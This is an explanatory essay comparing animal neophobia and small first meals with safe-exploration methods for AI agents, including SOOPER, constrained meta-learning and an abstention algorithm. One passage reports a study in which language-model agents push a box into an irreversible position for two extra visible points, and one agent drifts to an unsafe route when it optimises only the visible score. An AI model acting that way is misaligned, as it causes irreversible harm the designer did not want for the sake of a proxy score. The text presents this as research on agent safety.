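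Macaques raised in corrals, where they had little chance to eat anything harmful, behaved differently. They dropped the red, lemon-scented biscuit in nine of 30 trials and the plain one in 16 of 30. The hypothesis predicts this, but people had supplied all of the corral monkeys' food, so they may simply have learned that food from people is safe. In another experiment, island monkeys dropped new foods in 17 of 28 trials when they found them on the ground, but in only eight of 30 when a person tossed them.

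The most direct test compared three age groups of 40 monkeys each: about one year old, about two years old, and five or older. If neophobia grows out of repeated illness, the youngest should show little of it. All three groups dropped new foods more often than familiar ones. In total, the monkeys dropped new foods in 42 of 60 trials and familiar foods in 14 of 60. Johnson concluded that the result did not support the hypothesis, but wanted data on younger infants before ruling it out. A one-year-old has already had time to fall ill several times and to watch adults. In Johnson's pilot observations of infants about six months old, the adults around them mostly ignored new food.

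Illness does make rats warier, then, but it may not be where a monkey's neophobia begins.

### What a language model brings to a new task

Many AI agents run on language models, which learn during pretraining to predict large amounts of human writing. That writing includes accounts of people who suffered from deleted databases and failed experiments, so a model may have information about a danger that it has never encountered.

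An agent may not use the information it has. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five small grid puzzles. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing it straight down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner and earns a visible score of 45, while a detour that pushes it sideways earns 43. A hidden score, which represents what the designer really wants, is 35 for the irreversible push and 43 for the detour. The instructions explained the grid and the moves but did not mention safety.

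In every repetition of Gallego's experiment, Gemini with a fixed prompt made the irreversible push in all three attempts of the final round. Claude typically made it in two of the three. Instructions to reason step by step did not help. In another condition, the models reviewed their attempts after each round and wrote rules for the next, using warnings that marked a step as dangerous without giving a reason. By the third round, Gemini no longer made the push, and Claude had stopped in two of three repetitions. Models that reviewed only the visible score kept making it.

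A good starting habit can also be lost. In a boat race puzzle, both models at first went round the track in the safe direction. But when Claude reviewed its attempts using only the visible score, it typically ended up going the wrong way, with a median of 45 danger warnings in the last round.

Gallego did not include an agent without pretraining, so the experiment cannot show how many harmful moves pretraining prevented. The models also had no indication that anyone cared about the box, which made the test harder. Still, pretraining alone did not stop them from making an irreversible move for two extra points. The warnings came only after the harm, so the agents learned from their errors, which did no lasting damage because the puzzle restarted each time.

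### Priors from recordings and simulators

A developer can also train a cautious policy before an agent acts in the real world, using records of earlier behaviour or a simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built an algorithm called SOOPER around such a policy. The agent has a safety budget *d*, a limit on the total cost that it may expect to run up. At each step *t*, it may take an exploratory action only if

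cost so far + γ*ᵗ* × *Q* < *d*

Here *Q* is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so unfamiliar actions get higher estimates. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and we ignore the weighting. The agent may then try an action with an estimated cost of 3, but if the estimate is 5, it must switch to the cautious policy. Between runs, the agent plans inside a model built from the data so far, where it can explore dangerous behaviour without harm.

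In the SOOPER experiments, agents started with cautious policies trained under altered physical conditions, then continued learning under the true ones. They stayed within their safety limit throughout learning on all five simulated tasks. A remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, started with a cautious policy from a simulator. Across five repetitions, its reward roughly doubled during training while it stayed within its safety limit on average. In a separate simulated task, the cautious policy came from two million recorded steps.

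The competing methods started from the same cautious policies, so these comparisons test how well an algorithm uses a prior, not how much harm the prior itself prevented. The guarantee also covers expected total cost, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the agent never enters a particular fatal state. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning without resets to future work.

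### Priors learned across many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. According to *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), the goal of the safe version is a strategy that adapts to new tasks while satisfying safety constraints.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, do this in two phases. In simulation, where violations are acceptable, their algorithm learns one policy that is safe on every task and a collection of policies that each perform well on a particular kind of task. On a new task, the agent then:

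1. Starts with the safe policy alone.
2. Picks the candidate from the collection with the highest predicted reward and uses it in a small share of runs.
3. Increases that share as long as the results match the predictions.
4. Discards the candidate if they do not, and tries another.

The researchers tested this on a seven-by-seven grid where moves sometimes went astray and certain squares carried a penalty. On ten new tasks, their algorithm had about 50% less regret, or lost reward, than the best of three alternatives. All four methods started from the same safe policy, and none broke the safety limit. Training experience therefore reduced lost reward, but the experiment provides no evidence that it reduced harmful trials.

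The method's definition of safety is also risky where errors are irreversible. The agent chooses one policy at the start of each run and follows it to the end, and the safety limit applies to the average harm across runs. If the safe policy has an expected harm of 0.5 and a candidate's might be 10.5, using the candidate in one run in ten gives an average of 1.5, exactly the limit in the grid experiment. That may be acceptable if the harm is scratches on a robot, but if it is the loss of someone's only copy of their data, a single run with the candidate may destroy that copy.

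The theoretical guarantee also requires a lot of training. It holds with probability 1 − 26δ, minus an amount that depends on how varied the tasks are, and training begins with ln²(δ)/δ² sampled tasks. Setting δ to 0.001 gives a probability of at most 97.4% and requires about 48 million simulated tasks. Actual performance is usually much better than guarantees of this kind suggest, but only a simulator could provide that much practice.

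### Outside the range that formed the prior

A prior extends what happened in past cases to new ones, so it is reliable only when the new cases resemble the old. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee applies to tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In their grid, they chose a policy that was safe when the chance of a random move was 50%, the highest they allowed. At 70%, the same policy might lead into costly squares too often, and training would not have revealed this.

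SOOPER allows for some error in its simulator, but the real error must stay within that allowance. For example, a simulator might give a car's stopping distance as 2 metres, with an error of up to half a metre. A policy that follows the most pessimistic estimate and leaves 2.5 metres is safe on any floor within that range, but it will crash on a wet floor where the car needs 3 metres.

Developers can widen the range of training tasks, but this can make the agent too cautious. A car that always leaves enough room to stop on ice, for example, may never get between the tyres. Covering more kinds of task also takes many more examples. If tasks vary evenly in ten independent ways, halving the permitted mismatch between a new task and its nearest training example multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1,000. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the training phase offers little benefit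 when tasks vary this widely.

Wariness of anything new protects against a wider range of dangers, because it doesn't require information about each one. It works only if the animal or agent recognises that something is new. Quolls, for example, attack cane toads because they mistake the toads for ordinary prey.

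## Noticing that something is new and holding back

An unfamiliar object might be a predator or hide one, so an animal has reason to keep its distance until it has looked more closely. An unfamiliar food carries a further danger, because it may be poisonous even if nothing about it looks alarming. Researchers call both reactions neophobia, but they measure them in different ways. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new?*, describe the usual tests:

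- **Food:** the researcher offers an unfamiliar food in a familiar place, and compares how long the animal takes to eat it with how long it takes to eat a familiar food.
- **Objects:** the researcher puts an unfamiliar object next to familiar food, and measures how much longer the animal takes to eat.
- **Places:** the researcher measures how long the animal takes to enter an unfamiliar space.

### Wild rats and captive geckos

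Modlinska and Stryjek looked for both reactions in a colony of about 50 wild rats on a farm near Warsaw. The owner often moved hay and equipment around, the rats ate a varied diet of crops, compost and animal feed, and nobody had poisoned or trapped them for four years. In the first experiment, the researchers put out three pellets of familiar feed, one of them coated with a spice such as cinnamon or turmeric. The rats took the spiced pellet last in 11 of 15 tests. By chance, they would have done so in about five.

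In a second experiment, a box held 15 plain pellets in one compartment and 15 spiced ones in another. The experiment used five spices, each for five days. On the first day of a new spice, the rats took longer to pick up the pellets and more often sniffed them and left without one. The extra sniffing had stopped by the second day and the delay by the third. The rats took all the spiced pellets on 23 of the 25 days.

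Modlinska and Stryjek concluded that the rats were reacting mainly to a change in a familiar object. The rats took the spiced pellets without tasting them first and did not pause after the first few to see whether they felt ill. This fits the idea that rats used to constant change lose their fear of new food, but the study did not compare them with a colony in a more stable place. The rats were also unmarked, so a few bold ones may have taken most of the pellets. The rats carried every pellet away, and the cameras could not show whether they ate it at once, nibbled it or stored it.

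Szabo and Ringler ran all three tests on 22 captive tokay geckos. The geckos were slower to attack mealworms and locusts than the crickets they usually ate. Colouring the insects black or white made no clear difference. The geckos were also slower to attack a cricket held next to a piece of egg carton or a cardboard tube, but a plastic leaf that had been in their enclosure for five days slowed them just as clearly. The leaf had never moved before, and the researchers suggest that its movement may have alarmed the geckos. Relative to the length of each test, the geckos hesitated longest before entering a new space.

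The geckos showed little sign that neophobia is a single trait, which would make an animal that is slow in one test slow in the others too. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for only about 12% of the variation across the tests, although geckos that were slow to attack new prey also tended to be slow to enter the new space. An animal's wariness of objects is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a strange food.

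### Adventurous and conservative eaters

Some animals keep refusing a food long after they have stopped being afraid of it. *Dietary Conservatism* (Preston, 2023) describes four stages by which birds accept a new food. At first a bird only looks at it. Then the bird touches and tastes the food, and occasionally eats some. Later it eats the food regularly, but only when the familiar food has run out. Finally it eats both foods equally readily. Neophobia covers only the first stage. Birds that pass quickly through the rest are called adventurous consumers, and those that take much longer are called dietary conservatives.

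Birds can differ greatly in how quickly they accept a new food. An adventurous bird may accept it within seconds or after one encounter, while a conservative one may take months. One wild blackbird refused a food for more than two years. The difference seems to be partly inherited, since researchers bred separate adventurous and conservative lines of Japanese quail in three generations.

Researchers can tell the two types apart by letting the animal's choices change the food supply. They start with 19 familiar items and one new one, let the animal eat half, and then restore the total to 20 in the proportions that remain. If the animal eats ten familiar items, nine familiar items and one new one are left, so the next round has 18 and two. An animal that always prefers the familiar food will have only new food after five rounds. An adventurous animal usually eats the new items while they are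 still rare, so they disappear.

Preston lists tests on birds, fish, amphibians and mice. Every vertebrate population tested contained both types. Conservatives made up 8 of 10 robins and 9 of 11 blue tits, but only 4 of 17 great tits and 6 of 40 mice. These shares are hard to compare because the samples were often small and the tests differed.

It is not clear why conservatives persist when they pass up so much good food. If their caution protects them from toxins, they should be more common where toxic prey is common. One study compared sticklebacks from temperate waters with four kinds of tropical fish, assuming that the tropics have more toxic prey. Only 5% to 15% of the tropical fish were conservatives, compared with 25% to 33% of the sticklebacks in two studies. Preston notes that the tropical fish came from shops and that there is little evidence that tropical prey is more often toxic.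 Conservatives might instead benefit from becoming faster at finding and handling one familiar food. In an experiment with wild birds, both conservatives and other birds ate only familiar food when a predator seemed to be near, which suggests that familiar food is quicker to eat.

Competitors can also change what a bird accepts. Adventurous chicks became even more willing to eat new food when a competitor was eating food that was hard to see, while conservative chicks did not change. The evidence from blue tits is less clear because Preston describes one experiment in two ways, saying in one place that conservative birds became more conservative when a competitor was present, and in another that they accepted new food more readily when they could see what an adventurous competitor was eating.

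### How different a food must be to count as new

To find out how different a colour must be before birds treat it as new, Preston offered 20 wild robins in Dublin pastry baits in five colours, spaced roughly evenly from green to yellow as a bird would see them. About half the robins had learned to eat green baits and the rest yellow ones. Each day a robin could choose from four baits of each colour, and Preston scored each colour by how early the bird ate it. A score of 16 means the bird ate all four baits of that colour first, 0 means it left them until last, and 8 means it showed no preference. The table gives average scores calculated from Preston's statistical model of the first four days.

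| Colour of bait | Adventurous robins | Conservative robins |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| One step away | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Two steps away | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Three steps away | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Four steps away | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Both types treated a bait one step away as familiar, and their preference dropped sharply at two steps. Conservative robins therefore had a stronger preference for familiar food over clearly new food, not a narrower idea of what was familiar. After five days of tests, Preston gave the robins bitter red baits for two days, but this did not make them warier of the other new colours.

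Familiarity also grows with experience. Preston fed sticklebacks brown water fleas for one, four, seven or ten days, then offered them a second colour as well. After one day of brown food, conservative fish preferred it for about two days. After four or more days of brown food, they still preferred it when the four-day comparison ended. Adventurous fish soon lost their preference, and even ten days of brown food prolonged it by only about a day. However, Preston classified both the fish and the robins as conservative or adventurous by their choices on the fifth day of testing, so some difference between the two types on earlier days is unsurprising.

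### Mice that keep their tails out of reach

An animal may approach a strange object, retreat and come back many times. As Mahajan and Seymour point out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (2026), a single, fixed pessimistic prior cannot explain these repeated visits, because an animal that simply expected harm would stay away.

*Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022) tracked how mice responded to a new object in a familiar arena. The mice first investigated the object, then either engaged with it or avoided it. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, suppressed engagement.

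Shen and Dayan (2025) modeled the behavior of 26 of these mice in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. They counted a visit as cautious if the mouse kept its nose closer to the object than its tail throughout, and as confident if its tail was ever closer. All the mice began cautiously. Twelve "brave" mice switched to confident visits and later visited less often. Five intermediate mice switched but kept visiting at a steady rate, and nine "timid" mice never switched.

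In the model, a mouse near the object risks detection by an imagined predator. The risk builds up during a visit. If θ₂ is the chance of detection at the second step, θ₃ the chance at the third if the mouse has escaped notice so far, and so on, the total chance by step *k* is

*h*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θ*ₖ*)

The first step carries no risk. If the risk is 20% at the second step and 30% at the third, the total risk over all three is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Going back to the nest resets the risk, so several short visits can be better than one long one.

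The mouse's motivation to explore also falls while it is at the object and recovers while it is away. On a confident visit, the mouse can explore more because it spends less effort watching for predators, but it is less likely to escape if one appears. It goes to the object when the expected benefit of exploring outweighs the danger.

The mouse's attitude to risk determines how much weight it gives the danger. The model represents this with conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose a visit has a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 5% chance of losing 10. The ordinary average is a gain of 0.45, so a mouse that is neutral about risk should go. The worst 10% of outcomes are half losses of 10 and half gains of 1, an average loss of 4.5, so a mouse that considers only those outcomes should stay in the nest.

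Each visit without an attack lowers the mouse's estimate of the danger, but the more firmly it held that estimate, the less it changes. Two mice might both start with a 25% estimate of the chance of detection. If one mouse's belief carries as much weight as four past visits with one detection, ten safe visits reduce its estimate to 1/14, or 7%. If the other's carries as much weight as 100 visits with 25 detections, the same ten visits reduce it only to 25/110, or 23%.

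In the model, timid mice start with firm beliefs that long visits are dangerous, so they make only short ones, which provide little evidence about long ones. Their motivation to explore runs down before their beliefs have changed much, so they don't learn that the object is harmless. Shen and Dayan predict that even these mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

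Nine other mice met a familiar object in an arena where they had not seen it before. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse, which suggests that much of the caution was a response to the object's novelty. The model cannot reproduce the way some mice's visits became shorter over time. Shen and Dayan also could not tell whether a timid mouse expected more danger or gave more weight to bad outcomes. They could fit all the mice equally well by varying only how much danger each mouse expected, but not by varying only its aversion to risk.

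### Measuring unfamiliarity in machines

Standard reinforcement learning agents do not hesitate in this way. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with simulated agents and found that a standard agent never stopped to wait in 1,000 runs, while mice tended to hesitate near the entrance. The places the agent visited overlapped with the mice's by 20.9%, compared with 86.1% for a version changed to take more account of risk. These figures measure how closely an agent resembles a mouse, not how safe it is.

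To hold back from unfamiliar cases, an agent needs to measure how unfamiliar each case is. One way is to describe each case with a list of numbers and calculate its distance from cases the agent has handled well. For a clean-up command on a server, the numbers might be how many files it would delete, how old they are and what share of them have backups. Another way, common in robotics, is to predict what the sensors should read after each movement. Mahajan and Seymour explain that a large gap between the prediction and the reading can reveal a fault and trigger a protective response.

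To use a distance, an agent also needs a rule for how far is too far. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study such a rule for an agent that has no mentor to ask. In each round, the agent sees a case *x* and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The agent sees the result, with some random noise, only if it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

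The most familiar case sits at the point 0, where committing is known to pay. The distance of any other case from that point, written ‖*x*‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. Liaw and Plaut also assume that similar cases have similar results:

|*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *y*‖

Here *r* is the reward for committing, and *L* limits how quickly it can change. If *L* is 2, committing at a distance of 3 from a familiar case can lose no more than 6 units on average. The agent can therefore experiment near familiar cases without risking an unlimited loss.

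### The abstention algorithm

For *T* rounds and cases described by *n* numbers, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Mark out a trusted region that extends a distance of ln *T* from the most familiar case.
2. Divide it into small boxes, called bins, with sides of length *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)).
3. If a new case falls outside the trusted region, abstain.
4. If it falls inside, commit, unless earlier results have shown that committing in that bin is harmful.
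5. After committing, update the bin's average reward.

The agent treats a bin as harmful when its average reward is below zero even after adding one margin for noise and another for differences between cases in the bin. The noise margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. Suppose the average reward is −3, the noise margin starts at 5, and the margin for differences is 0.5. After one try the sum is −3 + 5 + 0.5, or 2.5, so the agent keeps trying. After five tries the agent has lost 15 units, the noise margin is about 2.2, and the sum is just below zero, so the agent abstains in that bin from then on.

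Inside the trusted region, the agent accepts fairly large losses in order to learn. With 500,000 rounds and one number describing each case, the region extends about 13 units in each direction and contains roughly 2,100 bins. If the reward for committing is 1 − |*x*|, as in one of Liaw and Plaut's simulations, a single try near the edge loses about 12 units, and the algorithm rules out losses larger than that.

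Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret grows no faster than

(*L* + σ²) × *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × *P*(‖*x*‖ ≥ ln *T*)

apart from a constant factor, where σ² measures the noise. The first part is the cost of learning inside the trusted region. The second comes from abstaining outside it, where the agent may miss up to 1 unit each time. For any fixed distribution of cases, regret per round approaches zero as *T* grows.

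This can take a very long time when each case needs many numbers to describe it. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the first part of the regret per round takes eight times as many rounds if one number describes each case, and 4,096 times as many if it takes ten. The proof also requires the cases to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the agent must know *L* and the amount of noise in advance.

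### Two impossibility results

Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent needs caution. Suppose most cases are familiar but a few are so strange that the average distance is infinite. This happens, for example, if the distance is 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time, and so on, because each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. If the reward for committing is 1 − *L*‖*x*‖, an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss from that round alone. Waiting a fixed number of rounds and then committing regardless of distance does not help, because the first commitment carries the same risk.

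In other situations, no amount of caution is enough. Suppose every case lies at a distance of *T*, and committing either always earns 1 or always loses *LT* − 1. The agent can only find out which by committing. With *T* = 1,000 and *L* = 1, a single try loses 999 units if committing is harmful, while abstaining in all 1,000 rounds forgoes 1,000 if committing is safe. Whatever the agent does, its regret in at least one of the two situations grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so regret per round never approaches zero. An agent that sees only very unfamiliar cases therefore has no safe way to learn which ones are good.

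The simulations match the theory. Liaw and Plaut compared their cautious algorithm with a standard one that explores without regard to distance, over up to 500,000 rounds. The standard algorithm did well when very strange cases were rare or committing was always safe, but extremely badly when strange cases were common and committing to them was harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations of these conditions. However, each case was a single random number, which is much simpler than any real task.

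The theory also assumes that the agent survives a disaster. In the model, a loss of 1,000 units matters less over a million rounds than over a thousand, so a longer run justifies a larger trusted region and accepting larger losses. In the earlier calculation for a potentially deadly food, however, a longer life did not justify a greater risk. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limit and suggest studying states that an agent can never escape.

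### The cost of too much caution

Szabo and Ringler explain that animals generally err on the side of caution because a false alarm means only a missed opportunity, while ignoring a real threat may be fatal. Like rejecting bitter foods, caution can be worthwhile even if most refusals are mistakes.

But the missed opportunities add up, and the animal or agent usually doesn't find out. In Liaw and Plaut's simulation with common strange cases, about 5% of cases fall outside the trusted region in a run of 500,000 rounds. If committing is always safe, the agent gives up roughly 24,000 units of reward and never learns of its mistake, much as a timid mouse never learns that the object is harmless. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical work showing that stricter safety limits slow down learning about rewards. They also warn that inherited caution can become harmful if it spreads to too many situations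 or persists after an environment becomes safer.

### Dangers that look familiar

Being wary of new things doesn't protect an animal from a danger that looks familiar, such as a cane toad that a quoll takes for ordinary prey. Robins treated a bait one colour step away from a familiar bait as if it were the familiar one, so they would probably eat a poisonous food that differed as little. An animal that falls ill after such a meal may also blame the wrong food, because animals tend to blame new flavours for illness.

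The abstention algorithm has the same weakness. Its guarantee holds only if a case close to familiar ones cannot have a disastrous result. Inside the trusted region, the agent commits the first time a case falls in any bin, because it has no evidence yet that the bin is harmful. If one of those bins contains a catastrophe, the agent will cause it before it can learn to abstain there.

On a computer, small differences can have enormous consequences. A clean-up command that an agent has run safely on hundreds of test servers may look identical on a live one, where the folder it deletes holds the only copy of someone's work. If the agent's description of the case doesn't include whether a backup exists, the distance between the two cases is zero. Developers can add more details to the description, but under Liaw and Plaut's guarantee, each extra number doubles the factor by which the rounds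 must increase to halve the loss from learning. The added details may also make more of the harmless cases look unfamiliar, as movement apparently made the plastic leaf look unfamiliar to the geckos.

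## Starting with an amount too small to kill

An animal that recognises a food as new can limit the danger by eating only a little. If the food is poisonous, a small enough dose makes the animal ill without killing it, and it can avoid the food from then on.

In 1974, Freeland and Janzen proposed that plant-eating mammals routinely start with small amounts of a new plant. Almost every plant species contains a different set of toxic compounds, and a mammal can break down and excrete only a limited amount of each. It probably cannot tell from a new plant's smell or taste what the plant will do to it. Freeland and Janzen therefore expected mammals to be cautious with new plants and to learn from how they felt after eating a little. They also expected mammals to eat several kinds of plant at a time, so that no single kind would overload the body's defences. *Role of plant secondary metabolites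 in mammalian herbivory* describes the proposal as predictions drawn from scattered findings in toxicology, so others still had to test it.

### Small first meals in rats, sheep and goats

Much of the early evidence came from attempts to poison rats. Around 1950, Rzóska studied bait shyness, a rat's refusal of a bait that has made it ill. According to Armour and Barnett in *The action of dicoumarol on laboratory and wild rats*, rats often take very small amounts of an unfamiliar food at first. If the food contains poison, they soon feel the effects and stop eating, and those that recover often refuse the bait entirely. Pest controllers got round this by prebaiting, which meant putting out harmless bait until the rats ate it quickly and only then adding the poison. The success of prebaiting suggests that small first meals had been saving many rats.

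Armour and Barnett hoped that rats would not learn to avoid food that had contained dicoumarol, a slow poison that stops blood from clotting, but some did. They offered 16 wild rats plain flour and sweetened flour, and 13 clearly preferred the sweetened kind. They then added dicoumarol to the sweetened flour for three or four days. After six days on plain flour alone, the rats chose again, with no poison in either food. Two now firmly preferred plain flour, and four switched to it after a few days. Seven still somewhat favoured the sweetened flour but ate a larger share of plain flour than before. The other three did not turn against the sweetened flour.

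Rabbits learned less from being poisoned. Rowley (1963), in *Field enclosure experiments on the technique of poisoning the rabbit*, found that only a small proportion of wild rabbits became shy after experimental poisoning with sodium fluoroacetate ("1080"). Many rabbits survive field campaigns that skip prebaiting, and Rowley suggests that most of them never recognised the bait as food. If so, those rabbits did not survive by eating a small first meal.

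The best measurements of how dose affects aversion come from sheep and goats. Du Toit, Provenza and Nastis (1991), in *Conditioned Taste Aversions*, gave sheep a food along with different doses of lithium chloride. The larger the dose, the more strongly the sheep avoided the food afterwards. A dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram of body mass produced a strong aversion, which is about the dose rats need. Sheep that had received a large dose with one new food were also warier of the next new food.

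The researchers then mixed the salt into the food itself, at a concentration of 2%, and let the animals decide how much to eat. After the third day, the sheep's daily dose of lithium chloride varied around 39 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the goats' around 27. These were about 26% and 18% of the 150 milligrams per kilogram that caused a strong aversion. A 50-kilogram sheep would have been eating a little under 100 grams of the food a day, and would have had to eat 375 grams to reach that dose.

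Du Toit and colleagues concluded that ruminants learn to avoid harmful foods better than people had assumed. Their results are good evidence that sheep and goats can keep their intake of a toxin at a tolerable level for days. The results are weaker evidence about first meals, since intake settled only after the third day. The toxin, lithium chloride, also tastes salty, so the animals may have been responding partly to flavour.

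Utah State University Extension reports that adult livestock typically eat small amounts of a new food and gradually eat more if it proves nutritious. They are less cautious when their usual diet is poor. Lambs whose feed lacked energy or protein readily ate new foods, while well-fed lambs were reluctant to. Eating new foods sometimes helps poorly fed animals. In one winter study, Angora goats grazed on blackbrush, a shrub too low in nutrients to sustain them. One group began eating woodrat nests, which contained plant matter soaked in nitrogen-rich urine. Those goats lost an average of 12% of their body weight, compared with 20% in the groups that never ate the nests.

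### Rats that mix their new foods

An animal that falls ill after a cautious meal still has to work out which food caused it. Textbooks used to say that rats make this easier by testing one new food at a time. Rozin and Kalat suggested in 1971 that rats tend to eat a single food per meal and leave long gaps between meals. By 1984, Shettleworth was writing that rats "wait long enough between meals for poisoning to take effect".

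Beck, Hitchcock and Galef (1988), in *Diet sampling by wild Norway rats offered several unfamiliar foods*, found little evidence for this account and set out to test it. They used 24 young rats, born in the laboratory to wild parents. Each lived alone for two days in an enclosure with ordinary chow in one food cup. The researchers then opened three more cups, which held new foods flavoured with cinnamon, cocoa and marjoram for 12 of the rats and the familiar chow for the other 12. Light sensors recorded each time a rat put its head into a cup.

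Both groups took about equally long to first visit the new cups. The rats with new foods then ate from those cups more slowly, and three of the 12 did not eat from them at all in the two days of testing, compared with one of the 12 control rats. Once they started eating, though, they mixed the new foods as freely as the control rats mixed helpings of chow. About 70% of them ate a second new food for 20 seconds within half an hour of eating the first for that long. If either food had made them ill an hour later, they would have had two possible causes to tell apart.

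Older observations agreed with this result. Barnett reported in 1956 that wild rats offered four new foods usually ate all four in the first feeding period. Even in Rozin's 1969 experiment, the one most often cited as evidence that rats test new foods one at a time, many of the rats ate two or three new foods in the first half-hour.

The rats may have been less careful than usual because all three new foods used a base diet that wild rats prefer over chow by three or four to one. Beck and colleagues also suggest that rats might start testing foods one at a time only after a food has made them ill, which would make sense if toxic foods are rare.

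Some arithmetic supports this suggestion. Suppose a rat has to wait a day after each trial to see whether it falls ill. Testing three foods one at a time takes three days, while eating a little of all three together takes one. If each food has a 1% chance of being toxic, the rat has a 97% chance of staying well and can then accept all three at once. If each has a 30% chance, the rat's chance of staying well is only 34%, and if it falls ill it must still find out which food was responsible.

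Other species may be more likely to test new foods one at a time, as textbooks say rats do. In the kangaroo rat experiment described earlier, most of the generalists began with only one of the three new foods. For Norway rats, the evidence supports small, slow first meals but not separate tests of each food.

### Tasting prey and letting it go

Birds and other predators can be cautious with each prey item by tasting it and dropping it if it is bitter. Biologists call this taste sampling, or go-slow behaviour. It is particularly useful when harmless prey mimic toxic ones, because taste can reveal a difference that the predator cannot see.

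Teichmann, Broom and Alonso (2014), in *The Application of Temporal Difference Learning in Optimal Diet Models*, calculated how much a predator gains by tasting. Their predator can attack a conspicuous type of prey or eat other food, which is worth 1 unit. Among the conspicuous prey, a harmless mimic is worth 2 units and a toxic prey is worth 1 − *t*², where *t* is its toxicity. The predator rejects a toxic prey after tasting it with probability

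*d* = 1 − 1/(1 + *d*₀*t*)

Here *d*₀ sets how well the predator can taste the toxin, and a value of 0 means that it cannot taste it at all. After rejecting a prey, the predator looks for another one nearby until it eats one. If a share *p* of the prey are mimics, its average reward from attacking is

*R* = [2*p* + (1 − *t*²)(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)] / [1 − (1 − *p*)*d*]

The top line is the average gain from each prey the predator picks up, and the bottom line is the chance that it swallows that prey.

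Suppose half the prey are mimics and the others have a toxicity of 1, which makes them worth nothing. A predator that cannot taste the difference gains 1,000 units from eating 1,000 prey, all from the 500 mimics. Its average of 1.0 per prey eaten is no better than the other food. If *d*₀ is 3, a predator that can taste the difference rejects 75% of the toxic prey. Of 1,000 prey it picks up, it drops 375 and eats 625. It still gains 1,000 units, so its average rises to 1.6. Tasting also raises the toxicity at which the prey are no longer worth attacking from 1 to about 3.3.

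The improvement from 1.0 to 1.6 depends on rejection taking no time. Tasting doesn't change the total gain from 1,000 prey; it only lets the predator eat fewer of them. If a rejected prey took as much time as an eaten one, the predator would again average 1.0 for each prey handled. Even then, tasting would help if the toxic prey were more harmful. At a toxicity of 2, the predator loses 3 units from each toxic prey, and tasting raises the average for each prey handled from −0.5 to 0.79, though the other food would then be a better choice.

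Teichmann and colleagues also assume that a predator survives its mistakes. The predator chooses partly at random, favoring better options, so it never gives up any option completely. At a toxicity of 5, attacking yields an average of only 0.47 units, but the predator still attacks in 37% of its decisions. About 6% of the prey it then eats are toxic. If those were deadly, only 11% of predators would survive 100 decisions. The researchers did not test the model on birds, and the value of 3 for *d*₀ is illustrative rather than measured.

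### When a small dose protects

A small dose protects an animal only if the harm rises gradually with the amount eaten, appears before the animal eats much more, and is survivable.

Suppose a plant causes noticeable illness at 2 grams and death at 10. An animal eats half a gram on the first day and doubles the amount each day it feels well. On the third day it eats 2 grams, falls ill and stops. Now suppose the plant kills at 2.5 grams instead. An animal that starts with 0.7 grams eats 1.4 grams on the second day with no noticeable effect, then 2.8 grams on the third, which kills it. Doubling was safe in the first case only because the lethal dose was several times the dose that caused noticeable illness.

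Delayed symptoms can be just as dangerous. If the illness from the first plant takes three days to appear, the animal will eat 4 grams on the fourth day and 8 on the fifth. If the poison builds up in its body, it will have swallowed a fatal amount before it feels anything. Some rat poisons work because of such a delay. In *The stop-feed effect of cholecalciferol (vitamin D3)*, rats given bait containing 100 milligrams of the vitamin per kilogram began to stop feeding within 48 hours. Commercial baits with no other poison contain 750 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram, and rats eat a lethal dose before they stop feeding.

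For some foods, no practical first dose is small enough, as when a quoll nibbles a cane toad. One rancher's experience suggests that the safe amount can also change from one place to another. A USU Extension guide quotes the Arizona rancher, who moved some of his cattle about 100 miles during a drought and lost many to poisonous plants. The related cattle he left behind, on equally poor land, had no poisonings from loco or lupine, two of the plants he named, though both grew there too. According to the guide, livestock in a strange place prefer familiar foods, even toxic ones, and stress may make the same dose more harmful. One rancher's losses are not enough to separate these explanations.

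AI agents can also try some actions, but not all, in a small dose first. An agent that has to delete 10,000 old files can delete ten and wait to see if anyone complains. Destroying an encryption key has no smaller version to try, and it may make everything encrypted with that key unreadable.

### Growing a set of safe actions

Where harm does rise gradually, an algorithm can start from options known to be safe and move outwards a little at a time. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such algorithm, SafeOpt. One application was choosing electrical stimulation settings for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting might cause pain. SafeOpt searches for the highest-scoring setting, but every setting it tries must score at least a set minimum, *h*.

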